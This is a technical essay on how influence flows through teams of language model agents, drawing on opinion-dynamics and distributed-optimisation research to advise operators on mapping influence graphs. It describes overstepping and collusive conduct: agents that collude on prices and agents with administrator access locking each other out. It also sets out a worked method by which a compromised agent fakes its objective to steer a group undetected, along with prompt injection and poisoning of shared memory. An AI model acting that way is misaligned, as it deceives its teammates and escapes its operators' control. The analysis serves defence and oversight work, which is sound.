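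Receivers that listen to each other are hard to split between different states, but this doesn't stop senders from leading them all to the same one. If there is only one sending sub-network, or if all of them promote the same state, every receiver in this model adopts the promoted state, however the receivers are linked (again assuming that their own signals don't contradict it).

The outcome also depends on how agents combine beliefs. In *Interplay between Topology and Social Learning over Weak Graphs* (Matta, Bordignon and colleagues, 2019), agents average the logarithms of their probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Each receiver then becomes certain of one hypothesis instead of holding a mixture, though two receivers may become certain of different ones. Which hypothesis a receiver settles on depends on how strongly each sender's data favour each hypothesis and how much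 weight those data carry when they reach the receiver. The hypothesis favoured by a sender with a minority of the weight may therefore get all of a receiver's final belief or none of it.

Matta and colleagues also consider an observer who sees only the receivers' beliefs and wants to know how much each sending sub-network influences them. In their setting, the observer cannot work this out if there are more sending sub-networks than hypotheses. Even with enough hypotheses, the observer may be unable to do so if the senders' data are too similar.

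### Agents that keep returning to their original view

The followers in DeGroot's model have no lasting attachment to what they first thought. A self-weight of 0.9 doesn't give them one, because it applies to the agent's current position, which others have already shifted. In the 1990s, Friedkin and Johnsen proposed a model in which each agent also keeps going back to its original position:

x_i(t+1) = s_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − s_i) u_i

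Here u_i is agent i's original position, or anchor, and s_i is its susceptibility, a number from 0 to 1. At s_i = 1 the agent follows DeGroot's rule, and at s_i = 0 it is stubborn. (Proskurnikov and Tempo mistakenly give 0 as the DeGroot case at one point but correct this later.) Proskurnikov and Tempo report that, unlike many models of opinion, this one is supported by experiments on small and medium-sized groups of people, but language model agents need their own experiments.

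If every member of the original testing team has the same susceptibility and its starting position as its anchor, the final positions in hours are:

| Susceptibility | P | C | W1 and W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 20.4 | 26.8 |

The team no longer reaches agreement, and the planner's influence now weakens with distance. It reaches W3 only through W2, so W2's anchor weakens it first and W3's own anchor weakens it again. Without anchors, the extra step would only delay the planner's influence on W3.

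Since the final positions differ, there is no single consensus to divide into influence shares. Friedkin instead measures an agent's influence as the average weight of its original position in all the agents' final positions. At a susceptibility of 0.9, this is 0.59 for P, 0.27 for C, 0.07 for W2 and 0.04 each for W1 and W3. The dominant component still has 86% of the influence, and W1 and W3 influence only themselves. Proskurnikov and Tempo prove that if all agents are equally susceptible, these averages approach the ordinary influence shares as the susceptibility approaches 1.

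### One stubborn agent against anchored ones

Suppose a stubborn agent at 1 faces a group of honest agents that start at 0 and have their anchors there. Each honest agent gives weight w to the stubborn agent and the rest to the honest group, and they all have susceptibility s. They move together, so their final position x satisfies x = s(w + (1 − w)x), which gives

x = sw / (1 − s(1 − w))

For w = 0.1, the results are:

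| Susceptibility s | Position after ten rounds | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The stubborn agent therefore captures followers completely only if they have no anchor. But a very weak anchor helps little, since followers still move 0.91 of the way to the stubborn agent's position. The denominator can also be written as sw + (1 − s), so the outcome depends on how the stubborn agent's pull, sw, compares with the anchor's pull, 1 − s. At s = 0.9 these are 0.09 and 0.1, and the honest agents end up just short of halfway. The weight they give one another cancels out, so talking among themselves does not protect them when they are all equally exposed.

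Anchors do help when only a few agents are exposed. Suppose only one of ten honest agents reads the stubborn agent, again with a weight of 0.1, and all ten divide the rest of their attention equally among the group. Without anchors, that one link eventually brings all ten to 1. With a susceptibility of 0.9, the exposed agent ends up at 0.16 and the other nine at 0.07.

Anchors also make the group settle sooner. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the final position by s(1 − w), which is 0.9 without anchors and 0.45 when s is 0.5. *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics* (2022) finds more generally that making an agent more stubborn can speed up convergence. It will therefore be clear quite early how far a bad agent can move a group with strong anchors.

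It matters a great deal which agents have the anchors. Suppose that in the original testing team only the critic has one, with a susceptibility of 0.9. P has twice C's influence share under plain averaging, but now the whole team ends up at C's original 9 hours, because C keeps bringing its 9 back into the discussion and nobody else brings anything back. P's original position has no effect at all on the outcome. A single slightly anchored agent among unanchored ones wins as completely as a fully stubborn one, only more slowly. (Here the distance to 9 halves about every 21 rounds.)

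In *Absolute centrality in a signed Friedkin-Johnsen based model*, Shrinate and Tripathy (2024) study this effect in networks of any shape, including ones where some agents move away from others' opinions. They find that a follower with an anchor always gains some influence over the final positions, and that members of a dominant component can lose all of theirs. If a misaligned agent is the only one that keeps returning to its original aim, a diagram of who listens to whom will understate its influence.

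The drawback of anchors is that they make agents resist good information as firmly as bad. If the stubborn agent at 1 is a tester that has found a real flaw and keeps reporting it, honest agents with a susceptibility of 0.5 still move only to 0.09. And if an attacker has rewritten an agent's original instructions, the agent will keep returning to the attacker's version.

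## From shared positions to shared objectives

If all five members of the testing team start at 30 hours, plain averaging leaves them there, because agents in DeGroot's model have no preference for one number over another. But a planner whose objective is to minimize testing will immediately start moving below 30, and the agents that listen to it will follow.

Engineers study groups like this under the name distributed optimisation. Each agent i has a cost function, f_i(x), that only it knows, where x is a position. The agents have to agree on one position, and the usual aim is to find the one with the lowest total cost, f_1(x) + … + f_n(x). *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2020) gives the example of robots choosing a meeting place, where each robot's cost is the cost of its own journey.

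In the standard method, which Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) review in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, each round has two parts. An agent first averages with its sources, exactly as before. It then takes a small step in the direction that lowers its own cost:

x_i(t+1) = m_i(t) − α_t g_i(t), with m_i(t) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here m_i(t) is the average, g_i(t) is the slope of f_i at that average, and α_t is the step size, which is the same for all agents and usually shrinks over time.

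### The objective that the group minimises

Multiply each agent's update by its influence share q_i and add up the results. Averaging doesn't change the share-weighted average of the positions, which we can call x̄, so only the steps can move it:

x̄(t+1) = x̄(t) − α_t Σ_i q_i g_i(t)

Xie, You and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed Random-Fixed Projected Algorithm for Constrained Optimization Over Digraphs*, use this calculation to show what goes wrong with the standard method when influence is unequal. Once the agents nearly agree, every g_i is a slope at nearly the same position, so x̄ moves downhill on

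q_1 f_1(x) + q_2 f_2(x) + … + q_n f_n(x)

The group therefore minimises a sum of the agents' objectives, each weighted in proportion to that agent's influence share. Agents outside the dominant component have a share of zero, so their objectives do not affect the total.

Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that all the agents converge to a minimiser of this weighted total if several conditions hold. Every cost function must be convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so an agent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't a global one. The slopes must be bounded, so that no agent can take a huge step. Some agent must be able to reach all the others, and the weights on those paths and on each agent's own position must stay above a fixed minimum. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the group can travel as far as it needs to,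 but their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the disturbance from the steps dies out. If the weights change from round to round, all the weight tables must have the same influence shares (a common left eigenvector).

### The testing team with objectives

Let each agent's cost be the squared distance from its ideal number of hours, f_i(x) = (x − c_i)², with ideals of 0 for P, 9 for C and 30 for each worker. Mai and Abed (2018), in *Distributed Optimization over Directed Graphs with Row Stochasticity and Constraint Regularity*, point out that quadratic costs violate the bounded-slope assumption if positions are unbounded, because the slope grows with distance. On a range of 0 to 30 hours, no slope exceeds 60 in magnitude, and agents that start inside the range stay there if the step size is at most 1/2.

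For squared distances, the minimiser of a weighted total is the weighted average of the ideals.

| What the agents minimise | Weights on P, C, W1, W2, W3 | Result (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 1/5 each | 19.8 |
| Share-weighted total, original team | 2/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Share-weighted total, P also reads W1 | 0.588, 0.294, 0.118, 0, 0 | about 6.2 |

The last two results match those of plain averaging because the ideals here equal the starting positions used there. But the starting positions no longer affect the long-run result. With step sizes of 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, the distance between x̄ and 3 after T rounds is 1/(T + 1) of what it was at the start. If everyone starts at 30 hours, x̄ falls to 4 hours after 26 rounds.

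When agents have objectives, a link also has to last to change which objective the team ends up pursuing. Under plain averaging, a single message from W1 to P in the first round raised the final outcome from 3 hours to 5. With objectives, the same message still moves the team for a while, but P and C then pull it back to 3.

The result depends on the shape of the agents' costs as well as their shares. If each agent's cost is the distance from its ideal, |x − c_i|, the planner's share of 2/3 outweighs the critic's 1/3 at every position above zero, and the team settles at 0 hours. Minimizing the unweighted sum of these costs would give 30, because three of the five ideals are there. With squared distances, a steeper cost also pulls the result toward an agent's ideal, provided the agent's weight is not zero. If C's cost is ten times as steep, the team settles at 7.5 hours instead of 3. Making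 W3's cost even a million times as steep would not change the result, because its weight is zero.

In *Information Exchange and Learning Dynamics over Weakly-Connected Adaptive Networks*, Ying and Sayed (2014) let each agent have its own step size, so the weight on an agent's objective is its influence share multiplied by its step size. If C's step size is twice P's, the two objectives count equally, and the team ends up near 4.5 hours when the step sizes are small.

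### Followers that keep a small pull of their own

With shrinking steps, W1 ends up at 3 hours, although its ideal is 30. With a constant step size, it stays a little above 3. For squared distances, a step of size α moves an agent from its average m to (1 − 2α)m + 2αc, where c is its ideal. This is Friedkin and Johnsen's rule for anchored agents, with a susceptibility of 1 − 2α and the ideal as the anchor. A constant step size of 0.05 therefore gives the same final positions as a susceptibility of 0.9 did.

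| Step size | P | C | W1 and W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 3.96 | 4.99 |
| 0.001 | 2.99 | 3.02 | 3.10 | 3.21 |

The workers' ideals appear only in the workers' own columns. If all three workers wanted 300 hours, P and C would still end up where they do now.

Ying and Sayed prove a more general version for agents that must estimate their slopes from a noisy stream of data. The dominant components evolve as though they had no followers. Every agent ends up fluctuating around a limit point, with an average squared error of at most the order of the step size, and the followers' limit points are "completely dictated" by the dominant components, regardless of the followers' own data. When there are several dominant components, each finds its own optimum, and the followers end up between those optima, as they do under plain averaging. Ying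 and Sayed note that such a network can arise when intruders send information and ignore all replies. They also mention a benefit of one-way links, which can limit the damage from outlier data. For example, a W3 with a broken sensor spoils only its own estimate.

No agent's cost function changes in any of these models. W1 ends up at 3 hours, but its ideal is still 30. If it stops listening to the planner, it will drift back towards 30, whereas a worker in DeGroot's model would stay at 3.

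### When the weights keep changing

Under plain averaging, changing the weights has no effect once all the agents agree. Agents with objectives keep acting on them after they agree, so a change in the weights can move the whole group. Sundaram and Gharesifard show that the group may never settle when the weights change over time. If the testing team uses its original weights for long enough, everyone approaches 3 hours. If P then reads W1's reports for long enough, everyone approaches 6.2 hours, and switching back returns them to 3. Each swing takes longer than the one before because the steps keep shrinking. At any late moment the agents nearly agree, but the value they agree on depends on which links have been active recently.

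### Corrections that give every objective equal weight

Unequal influence shares are a problem for engineers who want the unweighted total. One remedy is to choose weights so that each column of the table sums to 1, as well as each row, which makes the shares equal. This is easy when every link runs both ways but generally hard on directed graphs.

Mai and Abed instead have each agent divide its slope by its own influence share. In the weighted total, q_i × (g_i / q_i) = g_i, so the shares cancel. The agents don't know their shares, so they estimate them by running a second averaging process alongside the first. Each agent starts with a list that has a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, and repeatedly averages its list with those of its sources. The entry in agent i's own place on its list converges to q_i. The agents need only distinct labels and an upper bound on the number of agents.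 *Linear convergence in optimization over directed graphs with row-stochastic matrices* (Xi, Mai and colleagues, 2016) speeds this up with constant steps, so that for smooth, strongly curved cost functions the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. *Achieving Linear Speedup and Near-Optimal Complexity for Decentralized Optimization over Row-stochastic Networks* (2025) uses the name Pull-Diag for a related correction, which recovers the equal average of the agents' starting values by dividing each value by n times its agent's share.

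Xie and colleagues avoid the shares by giving every agent the same objective. They add a list of limits, one for each agent's cost, and all the agents try to minimise the sum of the limits. Agent i's private function serves only as a constraint that keeps its cost below its limit. Because the agents all minimise the same sum, it makes no difference whose objective has more weight.

Other methods, such as push-sum, have the sender do the work. Each agent divides its current value into portions and sends them out, along with matching portions of a counter that starts at 1. Each agent then divides its accumulated value by its accumulated counter to get the equal average. *Distributed optimization over time-varying directed graphs* (2013) combines push-sum with downhill steps, but requires every agent to know how many others it sends to. *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs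 in Decentralized Optimization* (2017) calls this a standard assumption in the field. An agent that posts to a shared channel may not be able to meet this requirement, since it can't tell who is reading.

Estimating shares doesn't help if the links keep changing, because an agent's eventual share depends on links that don't exist yet. *Decentralized Optimization over Time-Varying Row-Stochastic Digraphs* (Liang, Song and Yuan, 2025) gives the first method that reaches equal weighting in this case without requiring senders to know who receives their messages. Each agent tracks what fraction of its current value comes from its own starting value, and resets that fraction to 1/n after every round of averaging.

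All these corrections need a strongly connected graph, or at least links that together form one over each stretch of rounds. *Graph Balancing for Distributed Subgradient Methods over Directed Graphs* (2016) explains that every agent then receives information from every other. In the original testing team, no path leads from W1 to P. If W1's ideal changes from 30 to 300, the plain optimum rises from 19.8 hours to 73.8, but P receives the same messages in both cases. P must therefore give the same answer, so no algorithm can make it right both times.

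Mai and Abed's correction visibly fails if the original team uses it. W1's true share is zero and its estimate of that share halves every round, so after ten rounds W1 multiplies its slope by 1024. Its steps soon become enormous. P and C are unaffected and settle at 4.5 hours.

Adding the link from W1 to P brings W1 into the dominant component, and the correction can then give P, C and W1 equal weight, for a result of 13 hours. If P also gives W3 a weight of 0.01, all five agents belong to one component and the corrected result is 19.8 hours. The correction makes the objectives of W2 and W3 count as much as the planner's, even though a link this weak would otherwise give them only about 1% of the influence each.

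The return path can carry slopes instead of positions. *Push-Pull Gradient Methods for Distributed Optimization in Networks* (Pu, Shi and colleagues, 2018) uses one graph for positions and another for slopes. Positions flow outwards from at least one agent that can reach everybody, and slopes flow back to it from everybody. In one example, agent 1 sits at the centre of a star, with agents 2, 3 and 4 around it. Agent 1 gives no weight to the others' positions, but it adds up the slopes they send and moves accordingly. The three outer agents therefore have no influence share in the graph of positions, but their objectives still count in full.

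A system in which an orchestrator asks its workers how each option would affect their objectives, and then decides alone, has a similar structure. In a diagram showing only instructions, the workers' objectives would appear to have no effect. Pu and colleagues' two graphs together still contain a path from every agent to every other, so their method still needs information to return.

### Why a false objective can steer the group

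Bringing every agent's objective into the total also gives every agent a way to manipulate it.

In the crudest attack, an agent keeps its position fixed and needs no false objective. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that if such a stubborn agent can reach all the others, it still draws them to its position when they have objectives of their own, because the steps they take toward those objectives eventually become too small to offset the averaging. Sundaram and Gharesifard suggest that some mechanism might detect an agent this rigid.

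The impossibility theorem applies when the agents' cost functions can be any convex functions with bounded slopes. If an algorithm always brings the agents to the minimiser of the unweighted sum of these functions when all of them are honest, a single adversary can make the others converge to any position it chooses without being detected.

The adversary picks a target and computes the sum of the slopes of the honest agents' cost functions there. It then invents a convex cost function whose slope at the target cancels that sum, and follows the algorithm as if this function were its own. The target now minimises the sum of the honest agents' functions and the invented one. An honest agent that really had the invented function would send the same messages, and the algorithm would have to reach the target. It must therefore reach the target here too, and nobody can distinguish the adversary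 from that honest agent.

With the extra links and the correction, the testing team reaches 19.8 hours when everyone is honest. Now suppose W1 is compromised and wants 10 hours. At 10, the cost slopes are 20 for P, 2 for C, and −40 each for W2 and W3, which add up to −58. W1 therefore needs a slope of 58 to bring the total to zero. It can get this by pretending that its cost is 2.9x², as if it were a worker whose ideal is 0 hours and that cares 2.9 times as much as the others. The total cost is then lowest at 69/6.9 = 10. If W1 wants no testing at all, it can pretend that its cost is 138x.

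W1 could not have influenced any other agent in the original team, which had one-way links and no correction. The changes that gave W1 a fair share of influence when it was honest also let it take full control by being dishonest.

Sundaram and Gharesifard conclude that optimality trades off against resilience. Their filtering algorithm limits what an adversary can do but does not guarantee finding the optimum. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) still lists this kind of tampering with a cost function among the main difficulties in the field.

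### What the theorem requires

The adversary must know the honest agents' slopes at its target, and Sundaram and Gharesifard allow it to know every private function. It must also be able to invent a steep enough cost. The theorem requires each slope to be bounded, but it doesn't set a common bound that everyone knows. If every agent's cost had to be a plain distance, |x − c_i|, W1 could never claim a slope steeper than 1. Against honest ideals of 0, 9, 30 and 30, it could still choose any outcome from 9 to 30 hours, but nothing outside that range.

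Overlap between the honest agents' objectives is a more general defence. Gupta and Vaidya prove that, for differentiable convex costs, an algorithm can find the optimum of the honest agents alone, despite up to t faulty agents out of n, if and only if the costs have 2t-redundancy. This means that every group of n − 2t agents has the same set of best positions, judged by their true costs. Without this redundancy, even a trusted server that receives a complete cost function from each agent can fail, again because a false function may look like a real one.

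If one of five agents lies, the condition requires the costs of any three honest agents to give the same optimum. The server can then look for a position that is optimal for at least four of the five reported costs. At least three of those four reports are honest, so the position must be right. The testing team fails the condition because P, C and the workers have different objectives.

According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), this kind of redundancy can arise naturally in distributed sensing and learning, where many agents observe the same thing. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) notes that noise makes exact redundancy hard to achieve and proposes accepting an answer close to the optimum.

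Applying these results to language model agents takes care, because the theorem assumes a team that is guaranteed to find the optimum, and no team of language model agents has that guarantee. Nobody can write an agent's instructions and trained tendencies as a convex function of one number, and they may change with the wording of a prompt. Such an agent also doesn't take small gradient steps on a known function. The argument about lookalikes probably still applies. If a team gives weight to what its members say they need, and a false statement of need is as plausible as a true one, then reading the messages more carefully won't expose a member who lies.

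But the operators of an AI team usually have more evidence than the messages. They can run the software's tests themselves, and they generally know each worker's intended objective because they wrote its instructions. A tester that argues for no testing would stand out, whereas in the theorem every convex cost is equally legitimate. Operators can also give several agents the same objective and compare their answers, which works against one compromised agent. But if the fault is in a model that all the agents share, they may agree on the same wrong answer, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

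## Drawing the influence graph of a team of language model agents

The operators of a team of language model agents know what each agent reads and can find out who is able to change that material. This is enough to draw every arrow the design allows and look for the dominant component, even though the operators have no table of weights.

### What counts as an arrow

Everything an agent takes in is input to the same model, whether it is an orchestrator's instruction, a worker's report, a shared file, a tool's output, a web page or a user's message. Any of these can change what the agent does next, so each needs an arrow in the graph.

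*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on agents by the boundary they cross first: between agent and user, agent and tool, agent and action, one agent and another, or the whole system and its environment. At several of these boundaries, the failure is that the agent treats text that should be data, such as a search result, as an instruction. Even a tool's description can act as an instruction, because the agent reads it before deciding whether to use the tool.

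Influence through shared files is easy to miss because no agent sends a message. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) includes it by the rule that agent U can influence agent V if U can write to a resource that V can read. The paper treats direct messaging as two-way even when tasks officially flow in one direction, since the reply may contain false results or hidden instructions.

A pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows why such indirect routes matter. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each was instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. With every direct channel removed, a diagram of who could message whom would have had no arrows, but the agents still matched prices to the penny using the public board where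 prices were listed.

### The common layouts

If we count only the agents themselves, the usual layouts have these dominant components:

| Layout | Who influences whom | Dominant component |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | each agent → the next | the first agent |
| Orchestrator with workers that never report | orchestrator → workers | the orchestrator |
| Orchestrator with workers that report back | orchestrator ↔ workers | everyone |
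| Generator and verifier | drafts one way, feedback the other | both |
| Debate with a judge who only listens | debaters ↔ debaters, debaters → judge | the debaters |
| Shared record that all can read and write | everyone ↔ everyone | everyone |
| Shared record that some can only read | writers ↔ writers, writers → readers | the writers |

The judge is a follower in this graph, even though its verdict is the system's output. A judge that reads the debate once and then decides may still rely heavily on its own view.

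Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) also describes a message bus, where agents publish messages on topics and other agents subscribe to them. Here the arrows depend on the subscriptions. In Anthropic's example, a triage agent sorts security alerts and passes them to an agent that investigates networks or one that analyses identities. Both can ask a context-gathering agent for more information, and the findings go to a response agent. The two investigators and the context-gatherer form one component. The triage agent hears from none of the others, so it is dominant, and an alert that it mislabels misleads everyone after it. (If a language model routes the messages, it needs a point in the graph too, because it can drop or misdirect them.)

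### What happens when workers report back

Almost every orchestrator reads its workers' results, since the workers would be of little use otherwise. This puts the workers in the dominant component.

Suppose an orchestrator has four workers, each of which gives half its weight to the orchestrator and half to itself. If the orchestrator reads none of their reports, it has all the influence. If it gives each worker's reports a weight of 0.05 and keeps 0.8 for itself, its share falls to 71% and each worker gets about 7%. A single stubborn worker would again eventually bring all the others to its position, but slowly. If that worker is at 1 and everyone else starts at 0, the orchestrator is at 0.33 after ten rounds.

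Workers can also influence each other through the orchestrator, without direct contact. According to Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns, critical details often get lost on this route because the orchestrator summarises what it passes on. This loss of detail also weakens a bad worker's influence, but it may remove the details that would have exposed the worker.

How long a worker runs also matters. In the orchestrator layout that Anthropic describes, a subagent handles one task, returns its result and ends. Anything an attacker planted in the subagent's context disappears at that point, unless the result carried it to the orchestrator. Longer-lived workers keep their context from task to task, so anything planted there stays. Ending a subagent does not help against a fault in the model itself, because each new subagent starts with the same fault.

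### Documents that nobody in the team can change

A system prompt that every agent reads and none can edit acts as a stubborn agent in the graph. So does a web page that the team consults but can't alter, or a user who sets a task and then leaves.

Such a document can be a useful safeguard. Suppose the orchestrator and the three honest workers in the last example each take a weight of 0.1 from their self-weights and give it to a fixed brief at position 0. In the long run, the stubborn worker at 1 now moves the orchestrator only to 0.29 and the honest workers only to 0.24. Without the brief, they would all have ended at 1.

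If the bad worker can edit the brief, it can set the brief to 1 as well. Every agent then ends at 1, and the distance to 1 halves in under 5 rounds, compared with about 18 when there was no brief.

So the operators need to know who can write to each document. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes stores of text files that agents can share and keep between sessions. By default, a session can both read and write a store, and Anthropic warns that an agent tricked by malicious input could write text there that later sessions would read as trusted memory. If the sessions run one after another, each can influence only later ones, so one bad session can steer all those that follow. The system keeps every version of each file and records which session wrote it, which helps operators trace the damage.

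A read-only store avoids this problem because the file system rejects writes to it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a company with one read-only store for the whole organisation and a writable store for each user. But agents can't correct a read-only document if its author made a mistake or an attacker has already altered it.

### Two systems that developers have described

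In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They prompted the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and prompted the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear.

All the agents shared a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work, and they submitted their proofs to a shared code repository. Although the organisation chart puts the lead in charge, a helper's note could therefore reach any other agent without going through the lead. Leaving outside sources aside, the dominant component in principle consists of all 1,000 agents.

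Several important sources of influence were outside the team's control. The agents received a fixed list of 60 statements to prove, and software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining. Proofs had to be in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and an automatic grader checked each submission against a standard the agents couldn't weaken. A misaligned helper could have wasted a lot of the team's time with misleading notes, but it would have had a very hard time getting a false proof accepted, however many agents it persuaded. The developers also had a classifier check every command and file edit before it ran. Most teams do work that no program can check as completely, so they have less protection from a persuasive misaligned agent.

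The agent teams in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, are much smaller. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends three to five teammates for most work. A lead creates the teammates and gives each one a starting prompt. Any teammate can message any other by name, and each automatically sends its final answer to the lead when it finishes. Sessions that have the necessary tools also share a task list. The lead and the teammates therefore form one strongly connected component.

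Every teammate also loads the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. This file is a stubborn source if the agents can't change it, but an agent that can edit the project's files may be able to rewrite it. Anthropic explains that an IT department can install a separate CLAUDE.md for the whole organisation, which is also a stubborn source if the agents don't have permission to change it.

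### Why an arrow is not a weight

The Claude Code documentation shows that a message's influence can depend heavily on who sent it and what it asks for. The software labels a teammate's message as coming from another Claude session, not from the user. A teammate's bug report can change what the recipient does next, but a teammate can't approve a permission request on the user's behalf. In one mode, a classifier reviews each message before delivery and may block it. The same arrow in the influence graph can therefore have a large weight for information and zero weight for permission, so operators may need a separate graph for each.

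An official decision can also involve no judgement. A teammate that has to plan before it acts sends its plan to the lead for approval, but the software immediately approves it without the lead's review. An arrow labelled "lead approves plans" would suggest a check that doesn't exist. In the other direction, when the lead asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate can refuse and explain why.

Giving an agent a senior title may not give it much more influence either. In Anthropic's study of multi-agent problems, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game. Some groups were told to take assignments from one agent, the "CEO", while others had assigned roles or were simply told to form teams. The games were bad in every case, and the choice of prompt made little difference. The researchers assessed the games and the agents' teamwork, so the CEO could still have had influence, but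 the result is a reason not to base the graph's weights on an organisation chart.

The effect of a message also depends on the model that receives it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The arrows were the same for every model, but as the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

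An agent may give a written rule very little weight, but it can't discount a permission that the software enforces. According to Anthropic, the software settings that an organisation installs for all its developers override those of any user or project, except for a few where a stricter value still applies.

### Worst-case graphs and loops that include people

Since the weights are hard to know, Parisel's method assumes the worst case, in which an agent can use its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach. A worker with no access to the payroll counts as a risk to the payroll if it can reach an agent that has access.

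Parisel draws an arrow only if the possible damage is large enough. He arranges the organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at the top, and sets the distance between two resources at

2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains them both. Two resources that have only the top level in common are 1/2 apart, and two in the same department might be 1/8 apart. He multiplies the distance by up to 2 for sensitive resources. For a link through a shared resource, the influence potential from U to V is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For direct messages, it covers all the actions that either agent may take. The arrow stays if the potential reaches a threshold that the security team chooses.

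This works for finding dangerous combinations of permissions, but less well for finding a dominant component. A high threshold removes links within a department, and a bad agent may capture the planner through one of those links. A threshold of zero keeps every link, but then direct messages always count in both directions. If the testing team's five agents communicate by direct message, they all fall into one component, and the graph no longer separates the planner and critic from the workers. Parisel says his measure describes how a system is set up and isn't evidence that influence actually flows.

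People belong in the graph too. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) ask when individual members of a group of humans and AI agents can be held responsible for what the group does. They set four conditions. No member should bear responsibility without having contributed to the outcome, or beyond what that member could have foreseen. For every type of outcome, at least one member must bear a real share, and the shares must add up to the whole. They prove that no way of assigning responsibility can meet all four conditions if the AI agents are autonomous enough and the influence graph has a loop containing both humans and AI agents.

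The theorem doesn't cover a feed-forward group, in which influence never returns to its source. A manager who reads the agents' reports before giving the next instruction is in a loop with them, and therefore in the same strongly connected component, while a manager who gives an instruction and never looks at the results is in no loop. But managers also notice problems by reading reports, so removing the loop would be a bad way to avoid the theorem. The theorem also depends on a particular model of how agents choose their actions, and it is about who is to blame, which is a separate question from whose objective the group ends up pursuing.

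### Links that no diagram shows

Agents that behave alike may not be influencing each other. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". The same model in the same situation tends to make the same choice, so they probably didn't copy each other. Shared training acts like another stubborn source influencing all the agents, which makes it hard to infer the graph's arrows from behaviour. The agents' similarity may also explain some of the price-matching in the pricing game.

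One method for finding hidden links uses the agents' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. It calculates the mutual information between each pair of agents, which measures how much one agent's activations reveal about the other's. It then splits the resulting graph into groups where the links are weakest. In simulated environments with agents trained by reinforcement learning, the method found the groups the researchers had built in. It also correctly found no group when agents acted in a coordinated way without exchanging information.

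The evidence for language models is weaker. The researchers had a model read descriptions of teams, then recovered the groups that the descriptions implied. When a description's labels conflicted with its account of who interacted with whom, the model's activations mostly matched the labels. This falls short of detecting a secret link between two working agents. Mutual information is also the same from A to B as from B to A, so it might show that two agents are connected, but not which one is dominant.

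Agents can change the graph while they work. Anthropic gave three agents administrator access to the same machine and told each to rewrite a program in a different language, without mentioning the others. In many runs, one agent locked the others out by disabling their accounts or revoking their access. This in effect deleted the arrows through which the others could affect its work. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or never settled, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. If agents have permission to cut each other off, the operators' original diagram may soon be out of date.

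### Critique as a negative weight

Every weight so far has been positive, so an agent always moves towards the agents it listens to. Javed (2026), in *Graph-Theoretic Agreement Framework for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gives critique a negative weight. An agent's position is its log-odds between two options, such as "proceed" and "halt", so 0 means it finds both equally likely. Javed argues that if three agents criticise each other in a loop, their positions either grow without limit or oscillate forever, and connects this to endless debates and hallucinations.

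Javed builds on a model that Claudio Altafini published in 2013:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j |a_ij| (sgn(a_ij) x_j − x_i)

Here sgn(a_ij) is 1 for a supporter and −1 for a critic, so an agent moves towards its supporters' positions and towards the opposite of its critics' positions. A signed graph is structurally balanced if its agents form two camps, with positive links within each camp and negative links between them (one camp may be empty). *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) explains that the two camps of a balanced graph almost always settle at opposite values, such as 2 and −2. If the graph is strongly connected but unbalanced, every agent's position goes to 0.

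Three agents criticising each other in a loop are unbalanced, so their positions go to 0 in Altafini's model. Javed's own matrix gives the same result. He writes the process as dx/dt = −Lx, where the diagonal entries of L are each agent's total absolute weight and the other entries are the signed weights with their signs reversed. *Dieu khien he da tac tu* (2026), a Vietnamese text on multi-agent control, gives the same matrix for Altafini's model. With weights of −1 around the loop, the eigenvalues of L are 2 and 0.5 ± 0.87i. All have positive real parts, so the positions shrink to 0.

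No other set of weights can make this model diverge. The agent furthest from 0 always moves towards values no further from 0 than its own, so the largest distance from 0 can never grow. Lasting oscillation is also impossible, because it would require a nonzero imaginary eigenvalue, which L can't have.

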